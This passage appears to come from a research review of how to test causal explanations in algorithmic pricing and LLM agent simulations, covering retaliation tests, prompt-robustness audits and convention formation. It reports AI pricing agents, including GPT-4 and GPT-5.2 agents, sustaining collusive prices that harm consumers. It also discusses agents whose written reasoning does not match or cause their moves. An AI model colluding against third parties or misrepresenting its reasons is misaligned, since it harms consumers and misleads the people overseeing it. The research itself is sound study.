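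When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory, the profit gain was only slightly above the maximum of about 12% that the coarse list of permitted prices can produce by itself. When they reduced the weight on next period's profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. It then rose a little as the weight fell further, which the retaliation account doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues think this rise happened because the weight also affects how fast the algorithm learns.

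Removing memory has a similar side effect. It shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, so the algorithm tests each price far more thoroughly with the same amount of experimentation. Prices might then fall because the algorithm has learned the market better, not because it can no longer retaliate.

Hiding only the rival's price is a weaker test. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that algorithms can sustain high prices by "self-punishment", without responding to the rival's actions. An algorithm that remembers its own price cut can follow it with more low prices, which makes cutting costly even if the rival never responds.

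### High prices without retaliation

Several economists have shown that learning alone can keep prices high. Suppose an algorithm maximizes only current profit, and the last time it charged 1.60, its rival charged 1.47 and the algorithm earned 0.21. Both firms now charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. Charging 1.60 would now earn the algorithm 0.36, but its estimate for that price is still 0.21, so it keeps charging 1.78. The out-of-date estimate keeps its price high without any threat of retaliation.

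*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) summarises the main findings of this kind. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted algorithms update their estimates for every available price, including those they didn't charge, and prices fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin also trace high prices to inadequate exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza describe "spontaneous coupling", in which two algorithms make correlated errors as they learn together. For example, each may try high prices mostly when the other does too, so high prices look more profitable than they would be for a firm that charged them alone.

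In a 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. They accepted that overly optimistic starting estimates can produce spuriously high prices, but classed the collusion in their 2020 design as genuine because the algorithms responded to forced price cuts and the weight given to future profit affected the results. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because Asker and colleagues' result concerns short-sighted algorithms and Banchio and Mantegazza's concerns algorithms without memory. These results show that high prices don't require retaliation, but not that algorithms able to retaliate don't do so.

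*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports retaliation in every run that reached equilibrium play. It also reports retaliation in about 20% of the runs in which a price cut was still profitable, but there it was too weak to deter the cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under certain assumptions Q-learning produces grim trigger, a strategy that responds to any deviation with permanent punishment. Calvano and colleagues never observed this strategy, probably because a single experimental price cut would have ended cooperation between two algorithms using it.

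### When a price rise brings the same response

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, questioned whether a price war after a forced price cut is evidence of retaliation. They found that price rises also set off price wars, even though a rival's higher price brings a firm more customers and so gives it nothing to retaliate against. Algorithms could also settle on outcomes worse than competition and penalise departures from them.

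Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium. A rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards, can still deter cuts. Calvano and colleagues also argued in 2020 that the response was not purely mechanical. After a small forced cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both algorithms charged about 1.55 in the next period. A system that was simply drifting back to its resting point would probably not move further away first.

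But a low price in an unfamiliar situation may be left over from early training. The starting estimates are based on a rival that chooses prices at random, and the best permitted price against such a rival is about 1.58. These starting values make up only about 3% of the final estimates in the main experiment, but much of the experimentation that replaced them happened while the rival was also choosing at random.

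Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and ran several tests with learning switched off. Their price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one algorithm to cut its price for one period | The rival lowers its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut fails to pay in 946 |
| Force one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival lowers its price in 960 pairs |
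| Pair algorithms from different training runs | The average price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate an algorithm's best plan against its partner's fixed rule | The plan earns 17.5% more on average than the learned rule |

The last result is the strongest evidence against the claim that retaliation keeps prices high. The learned responses make a single price cut unprofitable, but a firm that knew its partner's pricing rule could plan a series of prices that would earn more than cooperating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries such a plan.

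Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their pairs were playing best responses to each other, with an average loss of 0.2% of profit. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the earlier measure allows only one price change at a time, starting from prices the pair actually charges, whereas their own lets an algorithm keep deviating. Differences in training also explain part of the gap between the two studies. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the best plan gained 10.4%.

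Their argument that the return after a forced price cut is mechanical is less convincing. They base it on the finding that, in 89% of pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually leads back to the same outcome. Calvano and colleagues found much the same thing in 92% of their pairs, but concluded that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. A rule written to punish for one period and then forgive would also return from every combination of prices, so the return alone can't show which interpretation is right. The low prices on the way back are more informative, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) bases its own case for punishment on them.

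So the Q-learners' response makes a price cut costly, but that response isn't specific to undercutting and doesn't deter the most profitable deviations.

### Motives inferred from what language models write

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) puts LLM agents in the same market. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Each saw up to 100 periods of history and its own notes from the previous period. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and profits came close to the monopoly level under the prompt that didn't mention undercutting. The August 2026 version adds 21 runs with GPT-5.2, in which the average price was about 1.79.

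Fish and colleagues intervened on single agents by changing their written notes rather than their prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. The same procedure with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, so the content of the plan must matter, even if erasing the notes also affected the price.

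This shows that a written worry about price wars can raise an agent's price, but not that the other agent would start one. For evidence of that, Fish and colleagues regressed each agent's price on both agents' previous prices. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent charged about 0.10 less for each 1.00 its competitor had cut. They interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment.

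A positive coefficient in this regression is poor evidence of retaliation, because a firm with no interest in punishing its rival would also follow a price cut. Its most profitable price falls when its rival becomes cheaper. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a firm in this market follows by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut. They also ran the regression on gpt-oss-20b agents told to care only about the current period, which gives them no reason to punish, and got a coefficient of 0.21.

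### Forcing a language model to cut its price

Tran and Yu applied the forced-deviation test to LLM agents. They made one agent cut its price by 10% in a copy of a running market and used the original as the matched baseline. They counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than the response of a firm maximising its current profit.

Of nine LLM pricing agents without special training, only GPT-5.2 met this standard. For each unit a rival cut its price, GPT-5.2 cut its own by 1.01, compared with 0.37 for the profit-maximising firm. Yet only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 thus retaliated even though there was often no collusion to protect. Text can also be misleading evidence of retaliation, since open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses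 but never retaliated.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two scripted rivals: one that copied the model's last price, and one that regularly undercut the model unless deterred by a costly price war. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Trained against | Profit relative to competition | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
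| A rival that copies its price | 1.50 times | 0.00 | Yes |
| A rival that undercuts | 1.49 times | 1.00 | No |

Both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every period, but their agents had learned different behavior, which makes this a case of equifinality. The first agent had learned to avoid price cuts that would provoke retaliation, but not to retaliate itself. The second had learned to match its rival's price, which sustains high prices when it plays against a copy of itself. However, these figures come from one training run of each kind, and only four of the nine runs against the undercutting rival produced a pair in which a 10% price cut was unprofitable.

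The size of the forced price cut matters too. With agents of the second kind, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the partner matched them, because the pair had settled above the monopoly price. A test that used only 20% cuts would have made the threat of retaliation look stronger than it was.

Removing an agent's concern for the future is harder with a prompt than by changing a number in a Q-learning program. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, and the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction. This might mean that retaliation wasn't keeping prices up, but the agents may not have become less patient, and their plans in fact mentioned price wars more often. Tran and Yu instead changed the weight on future profit during training. Against the rival that copied prices, agents that valued future profit learned to charge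 the monopoly price, while short-sighted agents undercut the rival down to the competitive level.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggests weakening only one agent. Its theoretical model predicts that collusion becomes harder to sustain if one agent is less patient than the other, or has less market data and so can't reliably detect a price cut.

### Separating punishment from relearning

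When learning is off, a rival's response to a forced price cut shows that its current decision rule reacts to that cut in that situation. Comparing the deviator's profits with the matched baseline then shows whether the cut raised them. Neither result shows that the reaction keeps prices high. To test that, a researcher could replace the rival with one that always holds its price and let the other algorithm continue to learn. If that algorithm starts undercutting, the original rival's reactions had been restraining it.

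If learning stays on during the test, the rival may lower its price because it has changed its estimates. In the earlier example, a cut from 1.78 to 1.60 reduces the rival's profit that period from 0.32 to 0.22, which lowers its estimate of how well 1.78 pays. Repeating the same cut from the same saved state, with learning on and then off, shows whether the rival is relearning or following its existing rule. If its price falls in both runs, the response is part of the existing rule, but if it falls only with learning on, the rival has relearned.

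Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Calvano and colleagues matched algorithms with new partners and left learning on, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. With learning off, as in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's own test, the profit gain does not recover.

Researchers can't switch off learning in the same way for an LLM agent, because it learns from the history and notes in its prompt even though its parameters stay fixed during a run. After losing customers to a cheaper rival, it may conclude that demand has weakened. To test for this, researchers could run another copy of the market in which the agent loses as many sales but the rival's price doesn't change. If the agent lowers its price just as much in that copy, it is reacting to poor sales rather than to the rival's price cut, and a brief drop in demand could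 start a price war that no firm had provoked.

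## Giving every agent a rule and checking the traces

A forced price cut tests how one agent responds to one event. Researchers who simulate cooperation often want to compare broader explanations, such as whether a group keeps contributing because its members punish free riders or because they copy one another. In a coded model, they can program each explanation and compare the results. With LLM agents, they can write each explanation into the prompt, but the agents' behavior then depends on how the language model interprets it.

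Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, developed a four-step method for this, called RePair:

1. Calibrate a baseline. Run the simulation without any proposed rule, and adjust its settings until the program works, the agents take the kinds of action under study, and the outcome has room to rise and fall. Then fix the settings.
2. State the mechanism as one sentence, add it to every agent's profile, and record in advance whether it should raise or lower the outcome.
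3. Compare each run with a matched baseline that has the same model, profiles, game description and starting conditions but lacks the sentence. Repeat this with different models and wordings.
4. Inspect the traces to see whether agents did what the sentence describes, and whether they did it early enough to have caused the outcome.

Calibration can reveal serious problems. In a public goods game, an instruction to maximise earnings left contributions near zero, so no rule could have lowered them much. Liu and colleagues replaced that instruction with a neutral one. In a simulation of housing segregation, they read the traces by hand and found that the program had ignored some households' decisions to move. They don't test any rule during calibration, so they can't tune the settings to favour one. But calibration also selects the language models. Four of the seven candidates for the public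 goods game passed, and the results may not apply to models that nearly always or never contribute.

A configuration is one model combined with one wording of the rule, the profiles and the game. For configuration *i*, the paired effect is

δi = *d* × [*Y*i(rule) − *Y*i(baseline)]

where *Y* is the outcome and *d* is 1 if the researchers predicted a rise and −1 if they predicted a fall. A positive δi therefore means that the outcome moved as predicted. The rule's effect is the average of δi over all configurations, and Liu and colleagues rank rules by

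control power = average of δi / standard deviation of δi

Suppose one rule raises cooperation by 8, 10 and 12 points in three configurations, and another changes it by −10, 10 and 30. Both effects average 10 points, but the rules' control powers are 5 and 0.5. Control power measures how consistent a rule's effect is across configurations and is unrelated to statistical power. Adding configurations makes the estimate of the average effect more precise but doesn't make the rule more consistent.

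Both runs in a pair start from scratch, so δi includes chance as well as the effect of the rule. An erratic model would lower a rule's control power even if the rule had the same effect everywhere. Running each baseline twice would show how much of the spread in δi is due to chance.

### More punishment, fewer contributors

In the public goods study, four agents play for up to ten periods with the usual 20 credits and a return of 0.4 per credit contributed. After seeing the contributions, each agent can pay to punish another. The first deduction costs the punisher 1 credit and takes 2 from the target. Liu and colleagues used 268 configurations across four models, with one baseline run and five rule runs in each. Their main outcome is contribution frequency, the share of decisions in which an agent contributes anything. It was 84.8% in the baseline.

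| Rule | Sentence in every profile (one of 26 wordings) | Contribution frequency | Control power | Punishments per run | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | "You put in about what you expect the others to put in." | +12.0 points | 0.59 | −3.6 | +0.98 |
| Inequity aversion | "You do not like ending a period with less than the others got." | +0.4 | 0.01 | +4.6 | +1.26 |
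| Negative reciprocity | "You are willing to spend to make a point" (even at a cost to yourself) | −2.7 | −0.11 | +15.6 | +1.45 |
| Money maximisation | "You take the option that leaves you the most credits." | −78.6 | 2.90 | −4.9 | −7.61 |
| No future meetings | "You will not meet these people again." | −11.5 | 0.38 | +0.8 | −0.93 |

Negative reciprocity means paying to hurt people who behave badly. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter proposed it to explain why people keep contributing when they can punish one another. The agents responded to the sentence by punishing more, from 6.7 to 22.3 times per run, but contribution frequency fell by 2.7 points. The fall (standard error 1.5) is significant at the 90% level that Liu and colleagues use but not at the more common 95% level.

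Average contributions rose at the same time, so the agents that contributed must have given more. Ranked by average contribution, negative reciprocity (the punishment rule) is the most effective of the five rules, and conditional cooperation is only third. Liu and colleagues chose contribution frequency as their measure in advance and were right to keep to it, but experiments with people usually report average contributions.

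The traces suggest why extra punishment didn't produce more contributors. Even in the baseline, 52% of punishments went to agents that had given at least their group's average, and punished agents contributed no more in the next period than unpunished ones. This observational comparison can't rule out an effect of punishment, since the punished agents might otherwise have cut their contributions. Restoring a saved state and punishing an agent chosen at random would be a better test.

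The ranking by control power partly reflects the baseline contribution frequency of 84.8%, which could rise by at most 15.2 points but fall by 84.8. Conditional cooperation produced most of the possible increase. The money-maximisation sentence is practically an instruction to contribute nothing, because keeping a credit always pays more, so its result is mainly a check that agents follow instructions. It ranked as the strongest rule in 99.91% of samples of only four configurations. With 40 configurations, only 80.4% of samples matched the full study's conclusions on all five rules.

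The 12-point rise doesn't show that agents became conditional cooperators either, because a sentence that simply made them more generous could have the same effect. A researcher could estimate each agent's decision rule with and without the sentence, and check whether the sentence makes the agent's contributions depend more on what the others gave.

### An effect that came too early

James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis reported in 2010 that generosity spreads between people in public goods experiments. Participants who saw larger contributions in one group gave more in the next, to people who had never met the original givers. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 16 agents at four tables for five periods, regrouping them each period so that no two agents met twice. Between periods, a screen showed each agent what the others at its last table had contributed.

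Under one rule, agents read that they tend to do what the people around them have been doing. Across 16 configurations, this rule raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93. The increase is weak evidence of contagion, because the average was already 7.3 credits in the first period, compared with 5.7 in the baseline, before any agent had seen another's contribution. Perhaps the wording of the rule implied that other people were contributing.

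The effect was 1.6 credits in the first period and 1.76 overall, so it averaged about 1.8 in the remaining four periods. It grew by only about 0.2 credits once agents could see one another's choices, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance. Agents copying one another may still have kept the early rise from fading.

A higher average would be weak evidence of contagion even if it had come later. Suppose every agent gives the average of what its three previous tablemates gave. Each contribution then counts toward three other agents' next contributions, with a weight of one third in each, so copying spreads generosity among the agents without changing the average.

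A more direct test for contagion would be to make one agent give 14 credits more in period 1 and compare the run with a matched baseline. If agents copy fully, its three tablemates each give 4.7 credits more in period 2. Those three now sit at different tables, so in period 3 nine other agents each give about 1.6 credits more, though none of them has met the first agent.

### What traces can rule out

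A mechanism can only work if every step between the sentence and the outcome occurs, so a trace with a missing step is evidence against it. In the segregation simulation, one sentence described the agents, which represented households, as thinking better of new neighbours after getting to know them. The researchers expected more contact between groups to slow segregation. But the share of actions directed at neighbours fell from 43% to 34%, so the sentence couldn't have worked by increasing contact. In a simulation of group discussion, a sentence about saying what you really think raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per run, but opinions didn't become reliably more extreme.

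Finding all the steps in the right order is weaker evidence. If agents see large contributions and then contribute more themselves, they may be copying, or they may have been about to give more anyway. Liu and colleagues accept that a trace compatible with a process doesn't show that the process was necessary or solely responsible for the outcome. Of their 23 rules in four simulations, 12 moved the outcome as predicted, compared with about one expected by chance. The rules clearly affect groups, but this count doesn't show how.

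To test for later contagion, Liu and colleagues suggest a further experiment, not yet run, that varies agents' access to one another's contributions. It would need four conditions, with and without the rule and with and without the screen. The part of the effect that depends on the screen is

(rule − no rule, screen shown) − (rule − no rule, screen hidden)

If the rule raises contributions in later periods by 1.8 credits both with and without the screen, agents don't need to see one another's contributions for the rule to work. If the rise without the screen is only 0.5, seeing contributions accounts for the other 1.3. The program would also have to hide each agent's earnings, because an agent that knows what it earned can calculate the total its table contributed.

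Removing the screen also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect behaviour. An alternative is to show each agent real figures from a different run. The prompt then looks the same, but an agent's tablemates no longer see how much it gave. If they would normally have copied it, the chain of generous contributions that followed the forced 14 credits should disappear.

Even a successful test of this kind wouldn't show how the rule affects a single agent. Every agent gets the sentence, so the comparison with the baseline measures the overall effect. In the earlier reputation example, that effect was positive even though the direct effect was negative. The first period is an exception, because agents haven't interacted yet and any difference must come from their own response to the sentence. To measure the direct effect in later periods, the researcher would give the sentence to only one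 of the 16 agents.

### Moving a sentence, changing a layout

The 12-point effect of conditional cooperation came from a sentence at the end of each profile. When Liu and colleagues moved that sentence to just after the opening in 28 matched configurations, the effect shrank by 7.9 points, to about 4. Moving the money-maximisation sentence made almost no difference.

Inequity aversion was even less stable. Moving the sentence turned an effect near zero into a fall of about 10 points, and half of its 26 wordings lowered contribution frequency instead of raising it. Some of this variation is noise, since each wording appeared in only 5 to 22 configurations. But the idea is also ambiguous, because an agent that dislikes ending up with less than the others has reason both to punish free riders and to become one. The average effect of 0.4 points may combine real effects in opposite directions.

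The matched baseline omits the rule without replacing it, so part of any measured effect could come from having an extra sentence rather than from the rule's content. Giving the baseline an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same position would control for this.

Changing a prompt's layout without changing its meaning can affect cooperation far more than most of the rules in the public goods study did. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with each agent's profile describing it as strategic and intent on maximising its payoff. They presented this description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Switching from the paragraph to the list reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points.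 The layout shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

Part of such a gap could come from garbled replies, which the program records as defection after one retry. The logs mark invalid replies, so researchers can check this.

A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports that when copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. Against four scripted opponents, the same change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. Play between copies also amplified the difference in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek. Testing one agent against scripts can therefore fail to show how much a prompt matters in a group. Changing only one profile in each pair would separate an agent's response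 to its own layout from its response to its partner's.

A matched baseline doesn't fully remove the problem. Both runs in a pair use the same layout, but the layout determines how much a rule can raise cooperation. From a baseline of 98.2%, no rule could raise GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by more than 1.8 percentage points, while from 23.0% a rule could raise it by up to 77. The same mechanism could therefore appear useless or powerful depending on whether the layout used bullet points.

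Ye and colleagues propose an audit, TRAILS, to find such problems. It separates changes to the simulation itself, such as who can interact with whom, from changes to how the prompt presents it. Researchers state their claim, decide which changes should matter to it, and test some of each kind. They can limit the claim to certain networks if cooperation depends on the network, but if it depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points, the result probably reflects the implementation more than any social process. Auditing everything would be very expensive, so Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim, and testing several models before generalizing to LLM agents.

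### Searching for causal paths

RePair tests explanations that researchers already have. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAMO*, try to discover them automatically from the records of many runs. A set of language models outside the simulation does most of the work:

1. They read background texts and propose variables and causal links, from agents' behaviour up to the group outcome.
2. They calculate the variables from the simulation's logs, for instance as ratios or moving averages.
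3. They keep a variable only if it makes the outcome noticeably easier to predict, and drop any that later become redundant.
4. When the data can't settle which of two variables causes the other, they run the simulation in matched pairs that differ only in the value of the suspected cause.

CAMO aims to find the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting the outcome. In the fishing game, next month's stock depends directly on only the present stock and the total catch. The agents' arguments affect it only through the catch. Because stock and catch alone would explain very little, CAMO then traces paths back from the boundary to the agents' behaviour and the simulation's settings.

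Yu and colleagues tested CAMO on a simulated delivery platform whose causal links they knew but hid from it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, CAMO found all 13 links among the logged variables and added one false link. With a smaller DeepSeek model, it also found all 13 but added nine false ones. A standard statistical method found five of the links with the right direction and added 15 false ones.

CAMO seems to depend more on the background literature than on the paired runs. In a test with GPT-5 mini, removing the paired runs raised the number of errors in the causal graph from 5 to 10, while removing the literature and the proposals based on it raised it to 23. CAMO may therefore do well partly because the simulated platform works as the literature suggests. Reversing a few links in the simulator, so that the literature was wrong, would show whether CAMO can learn from runs that contradict the literature.

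Yu and colleagues also tested CAMO on two simulations without known causal graphs by having it rank interventions. On average, three of its top five interventions worked, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 for the best competing method, depending on the outcome. The outcomes were coordination, opinion polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages, so CAMO remains untested on social dilemmas.

A path in CAMO's output may not describe individual agents. Yu and colleagues reduced each run to a single row of data for the standard statistical methods. If a CAMO variable is also an average over all agents in a run, reading a link from "punishment" to "contributions" as a fact about single agents would be an ecological fallacy. CAMO can also miss causes that aren't in the logs.

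### The reasons agents give

Many LLM agents write out their reasoning before they move, so their logs often contain a kind of explanation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses another language model to check the reasoning of agents in cooperation games for 17 kinds of justification, such as raising everyone's total payoff or following a social norm. It adapts a method that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues introduced in 2025. Such counts describe what agents write, which may differ from what makes them cooperate.

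*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) splits this problem in two in a study of LLM agents playing poker. One part is whether an agent makes the move it announces. When agents had to state their decision on a labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a different move only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. When a program instead guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, Claude's apparent contradiction rate was 26%. Most of those contradictions were the program's errors, because the agents mentioned several possible moves before choosing one. A researcher who searches transcripts for words like "cooperate" could make the same mistake.

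Claude was less reliable on the other part, which is whether the announced decision follows from the reasoning. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated a rule under which it should raise, then only matched the current bet because its hand was "marginal". It misapplied its own rule like this in 11% of decisions, nearly always on the cautious side, while DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in about 3%. Telling Claude to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved its error rate.

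The equivalent in a cooperation game would be an agent that writes "I match what the others gave", notes that they gave 15 credits, and contributes 10. Someone who classified the agent by its written reasoning would call it a conditional cooperator and miss its steady tendency to give less than its rule requires.

Even when the reasoning leads logically to the move, it may not have caused it, since a model can choose a move and then write a justification. Wang cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant cues added to prompts changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) stops a model after each sentence of its reasoning and asks what it believes and what it would do. Beliefs tend to change before the chosen action does, which suggests that the reasoning isn't all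 written after the model has chosen. But some of these beliefs never appear in the written reasoning, and a belief that changes before the action may not be its cause.

Lanham and colleagues altered a model's reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes. In a cooperation game, a researcher could let an agent write "the others gave 15, so I will too", change the 15 to 5, and have the agent continue. If it still gives 15, the stated reason probably wasn't driving its choice. The agent might also notice that the edited figure contradicts the record in its prompt, so the researcher should also run a version in which the record is changed to match. Sometimes timing alone can rule out a reason. If an agent in the contagion study explained its first contribution by what the others had given, the explanation would have to be wrong, because the agent hadn't yet seen anyone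 contribute.

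## Why evidence about single agents does not settle the group outcome

Groups of language-model agents can reliably settle on a choice that the agents didn't favour when tested individually. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) demonstrated this with the naming game, in which two players score points if they pick the same name, whichever name it is.

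### The naming game

In the main experiments, a program repeatedly pairs two of 24 agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five meetings and describes a game with one partner, without mentioning a group. Nothing rewards agreement across the group, but whole groups, including groups of 200, came to use a single letter.

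To test whether individual preferences determined the winning letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list of letters to Q and M and asked agents with empty memories to choose between them, 5,000 or 10,000 times per model. They then ran 40 groups of each model. In another experiment, they started groups in which everyone used the same letter, made some agents always use the other one, and counted how many of these committed agents it took to make the rest switch.

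| Model | Chose M with no memory | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the individual preferences differs significantly from an even split. Llama 3 chose M slightly less than half the time, so a small undetected preference for M can't explain why all 40 of its groups settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and overturning either letter took the same number of committed agents, five.

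In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a convention. Among Llama 3 agents, a single committed agent in 48 could overturn the convention Q, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. A group of fishing agents that has kept to an agreed limit for many rounds might abandon it just as easily, but the naming game can't show this because its players never gain by exploiting each other.

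### What the individual test missed

The bias towards M was already present in how single agents responded to experience, but the individual test only covered an agent's first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues also recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent did after one or two meetings. After one meeting, it almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched if it hadn't, and its choices were still balanced overall. The imbalance appeared after two failed meetings in a row:

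- If it had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8% of the time.
- If it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

An agent with no preference between the letters would have produced the same percentage in both cases. A researcher could have found the difference by questioning one agent about invented histories. But predicting which letter wins also requires knowing how often each history occurs, which depends on how the agents interact. After one meeting, the agent's choices leaned very slightly towards Q, which went on to lose.

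In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) calculated group outcomes from a single agent's complete decision rule. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can be in (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 memory states. For each state, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, then simulated groups of agents that drew their moves from these probabilities. The outcomes closely matched those of groups run with live language models in the three cases they compared.

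In a very large group, chance averages out, and the share *x*k of agents in memory state *k* changes according to

d*x*k/d*t* = −*x*k + sum over *i* and *j* of *x*i *x*j *P*k(*i*, *j*)

where *P*k(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term counts agents that leave state *k*, and the second counts agents that enter it.

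Group size changes the outcome even when every agent follows the same rule. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck in the first few meetings soon fills every agent's memory. Early luck matters less in a large group, so the imbalance in the decision rule determines which word the group adopts. GPT-4o agents initially had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% at the smallest of four group sizes to 100% at the largest. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

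Facts about a single agent can settle the group outcome if they include its whole decision rule, all the other agents follow the same rule, and the researcher knows how many agents there are and who meets whom. Few simulations of cooperation meet these conditions. An agent that keeps free-form notes has no short list of memory states, and groups often mix different models.

The decision rule may also depend on group size. Naming-game agents can't respond to group size because their prompt doesn't mention a group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how agents' opinions depend on the group's overall opinion, in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence tended to be as strong or stronger, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to be weaker. A rule measured in a group of 20 would therefore be somewhat wrong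 for a group of 500.

### Had the models seen the game before?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have reproduced research findings from their training data instead of developing conventions spontaneously. They showed 14 models the game's rules, without any history, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge on one option.

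Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code prunes an agent's list of words after a match, which would make agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend pruning as a standard part of the naming game. The follow-up study is a better answer, because its agents store their last five meetings with no pruning step, and groups still agree on a word.

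On data leakage, the reply makes three main points:

- When asked, every model tested answered that it was playing against one opponent, so the agents were probably not acting out a known result about groups.
- Agents that stuck to their first successful word would prevent wider agreement, because different pairs start with different words.
- Agents that were merely reproducing a known result would not give up an established convention, as they did when faced with a committed minority.

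The second point still holds if agents also switch after a failure. Suppose there are two letters, Q and M, and every agent keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch. When an agent that plays Q meets one that plays M, both switch, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. A group that starts evenly divided stays that way, so the advice the models gave can't produce agreement by itself. A slightly richer rule, such as playing whichever letter appears most often in memory, could produce agreement, and a model could have learned that rule from its training data too.

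The reply is convincing against the idea that agents knew the outcome in advance and acted it out, but less convincing against the idea that they learned how to play from published research. Recall also doesn't readily explain the collective bias, since the literature on coordination games gives no reason to expect M to beat Q.

If a simulation uses agents to stand in for people, a convention the agents learned from social science literature is poor evidence about how human conventions form. If the simulation is meant to predict what AI agents will do, the origin of their decision rule matters less, because the models that companies deploy were trained on the same literature. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as proxies for people.

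Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would work and suggest inventing a new one. A simpler test would keep the game but add a rule that penalizes following the usual advice. For example, an agent could lose 50 points for repeating a letter straight after it matched, whether or not the letters match again. Agents that rely on what they remember about coordination games would still settle on one letter and lose points in nearly every meeting, while agents that respond to the stated payoffs would keep changing letters. Researchers would first have to check that the agents understood the new rule.

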